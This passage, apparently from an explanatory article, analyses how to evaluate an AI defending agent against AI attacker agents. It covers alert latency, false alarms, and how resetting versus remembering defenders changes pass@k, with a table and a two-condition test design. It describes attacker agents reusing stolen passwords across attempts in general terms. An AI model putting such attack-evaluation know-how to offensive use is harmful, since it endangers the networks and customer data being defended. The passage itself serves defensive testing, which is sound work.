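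The defender also has to act in time. If the attacker takes eight more steps before the defender can block it, only an alert in the first 23 steps will help, and the attack succeeds 31% of the time instead of 19%. Help Net Security quotes security researcher Florian Roth, who points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down a working system can take an hour. A test that lets the defending agent disconnect any machine immediately will overstate the agent's value to a company where a manager has to approve the disconnection.

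False alarms add to the delay. If the company's network has 20,000 ordinary actions a day and the defender flags 0.1% of them, it raises 20 false alarms a day. A full 32-step attack produces between one and two real alerts on average. Whoever reads the alerts has to find the real ones among the false alarms, so a defender that is very good at noticing attacks may still fail to stop them.

### Defenders that remember earlier attacks

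Evaluators who report pass@k for attacks usually restore the network and restart both agents before each attempt. This keeps the attempts independent and simplifies the calculation, but it erases everything the defender learned from earlier attempts.

Suppose a defender has a 5% chance of detecting an attack at each of 32 steps, and the attack succeeds only if the defender misses all of them. A single attempt then succeeds 19% of the time. A defender that starts afresh each time has the same chance of stopping each attempt, while one that remembers earlier attempts can look for the same signs again. The next table compares the fresh defender with two that remember. After each attack they catch, one adds 1 percentage point to its detection rate per step (5%, 6%, 7% and so on), and the other doubles its rate, up to 100%.

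| Attempts (*k*) | Starts afresh each time | Gains 1 point per caught attack | Doubles after each caught attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 3 | 48% | 37% | 22% |
| 5 | 66% | 45% | 22% |
| 10 | 88% | 50% | 22% |

An attacker with ten attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once against a defender that starts afresh each time. The chance is about one in two against a defender that learns slowly. Against one that learns quickly, attempts after the second add almost nothing to the chance of success. Resetting the defender between attempts therefore overstates pass@k for any company whose defender improves with experience, and the error grows with the number of attempts.

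The reset figure still applies when the attacks target separate companies. If criminals attack ten companies that use the same defending agent and share no information, each company's defender faces the attack for the first time. If the attacks are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one company loses its data is 88%.

Memory can also help the attacker, which may learn which machines are weak or use passwords stolen in a failed attack to help the next one. If the evaluators reset the defender but let the attacker remember, they will overstate the danger even more. If both remember, the success rate could rise or fall with each attempt. A defending model can also forget. In sessions of more than eight hours, the attackers in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* lost passwords and other findings when the software shortened their records, and a defender on the same software could lose its notes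 in the same way.

The broadband company should therefore run one test in which it resets the network and both agents before every attack, and another in which it runs ten attacks in a row on the same network and the defender keeps its notes and any changes it made. Ordinary traffic should continue between attacks, because a defender that closes another service after every intrusion may leave the network secure but unusable.

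The usual pass@k estimator doesn't work for the second condition, because it treats all attempts as interchangeable and here the first attack differs from the tenth. The company has to run complete sequences and count how many contain at least one success. Twenty sequences of ten attacks take up to 200 runs but provide only 20 results, so if half the sequences contain a success, the 95% interval is about 30% to 70%. The company can save money by stopping a sequence at the first success, as long as a program confirms that the attacker copied a planted customer record.
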